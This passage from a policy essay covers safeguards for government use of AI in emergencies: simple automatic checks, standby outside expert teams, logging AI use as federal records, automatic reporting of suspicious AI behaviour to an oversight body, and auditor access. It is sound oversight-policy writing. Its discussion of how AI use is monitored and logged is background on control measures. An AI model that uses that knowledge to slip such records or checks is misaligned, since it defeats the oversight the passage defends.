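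Those checks have to keep working during the crisis. Vaintrob expects agencies to drop burdensome safeguards when they are short of time, and so recommends a few strong ones that are easy to follow and, where possible, automatic. The report on adoption also proposes teams of outside AI experts that the government could bring in at short notice, and backup systems with qualified staff to take over when automated ones fail. A standby team might be particularly useful for the second condition, since its members could confirm a danger from outside the agency that wants more power. They would need to get security clearances and declare their ties to AI companies in advance.

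Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* focuses more on abuse than on haste. It notes that governments depend on people to carry out orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. An AI system that simply obeys would remove that protection. In the inequality, this is part of the loss of legitimacy from moving to the highest level of reliance, and it could be very large where the system controls weapons, surveillance or arrests.

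Its proposals include requiring the government to log its use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, automatically reporting suspicious AI behaviour to an oversight body, and protecting whistleblowers who go to Congress about secret programmes. They would also give government auditors more capacity to examine AI in national security, and help legislators and judges use AI. Some of these measures would take almost no time in an emergency. For instance, a log records a recommendation as the system makes it, and an auditor can read the log the following week.

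An investigator would need officials' own messages as well as the AI system's logs, and those messages can disappear, as they did in the grants case. The investigator needs to know what the official asked, what evidence the official saw, how long the official took and whether anyone objected. The uses that most need checking are also often classified. Congress could give a small committee access to the records of those uses, but it would have to do so before the emergency, while an administration has less excuse to refuse.

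Forethought concedes that such rules may slow the adoption of AI, and prefers those that add protection without reducing capability much. It is sensible to introduce those first. A legislature could require logs and end dates for every agency this year, and wait until it has some records to examine before taking up the harder question of when an AI system may act without approval.
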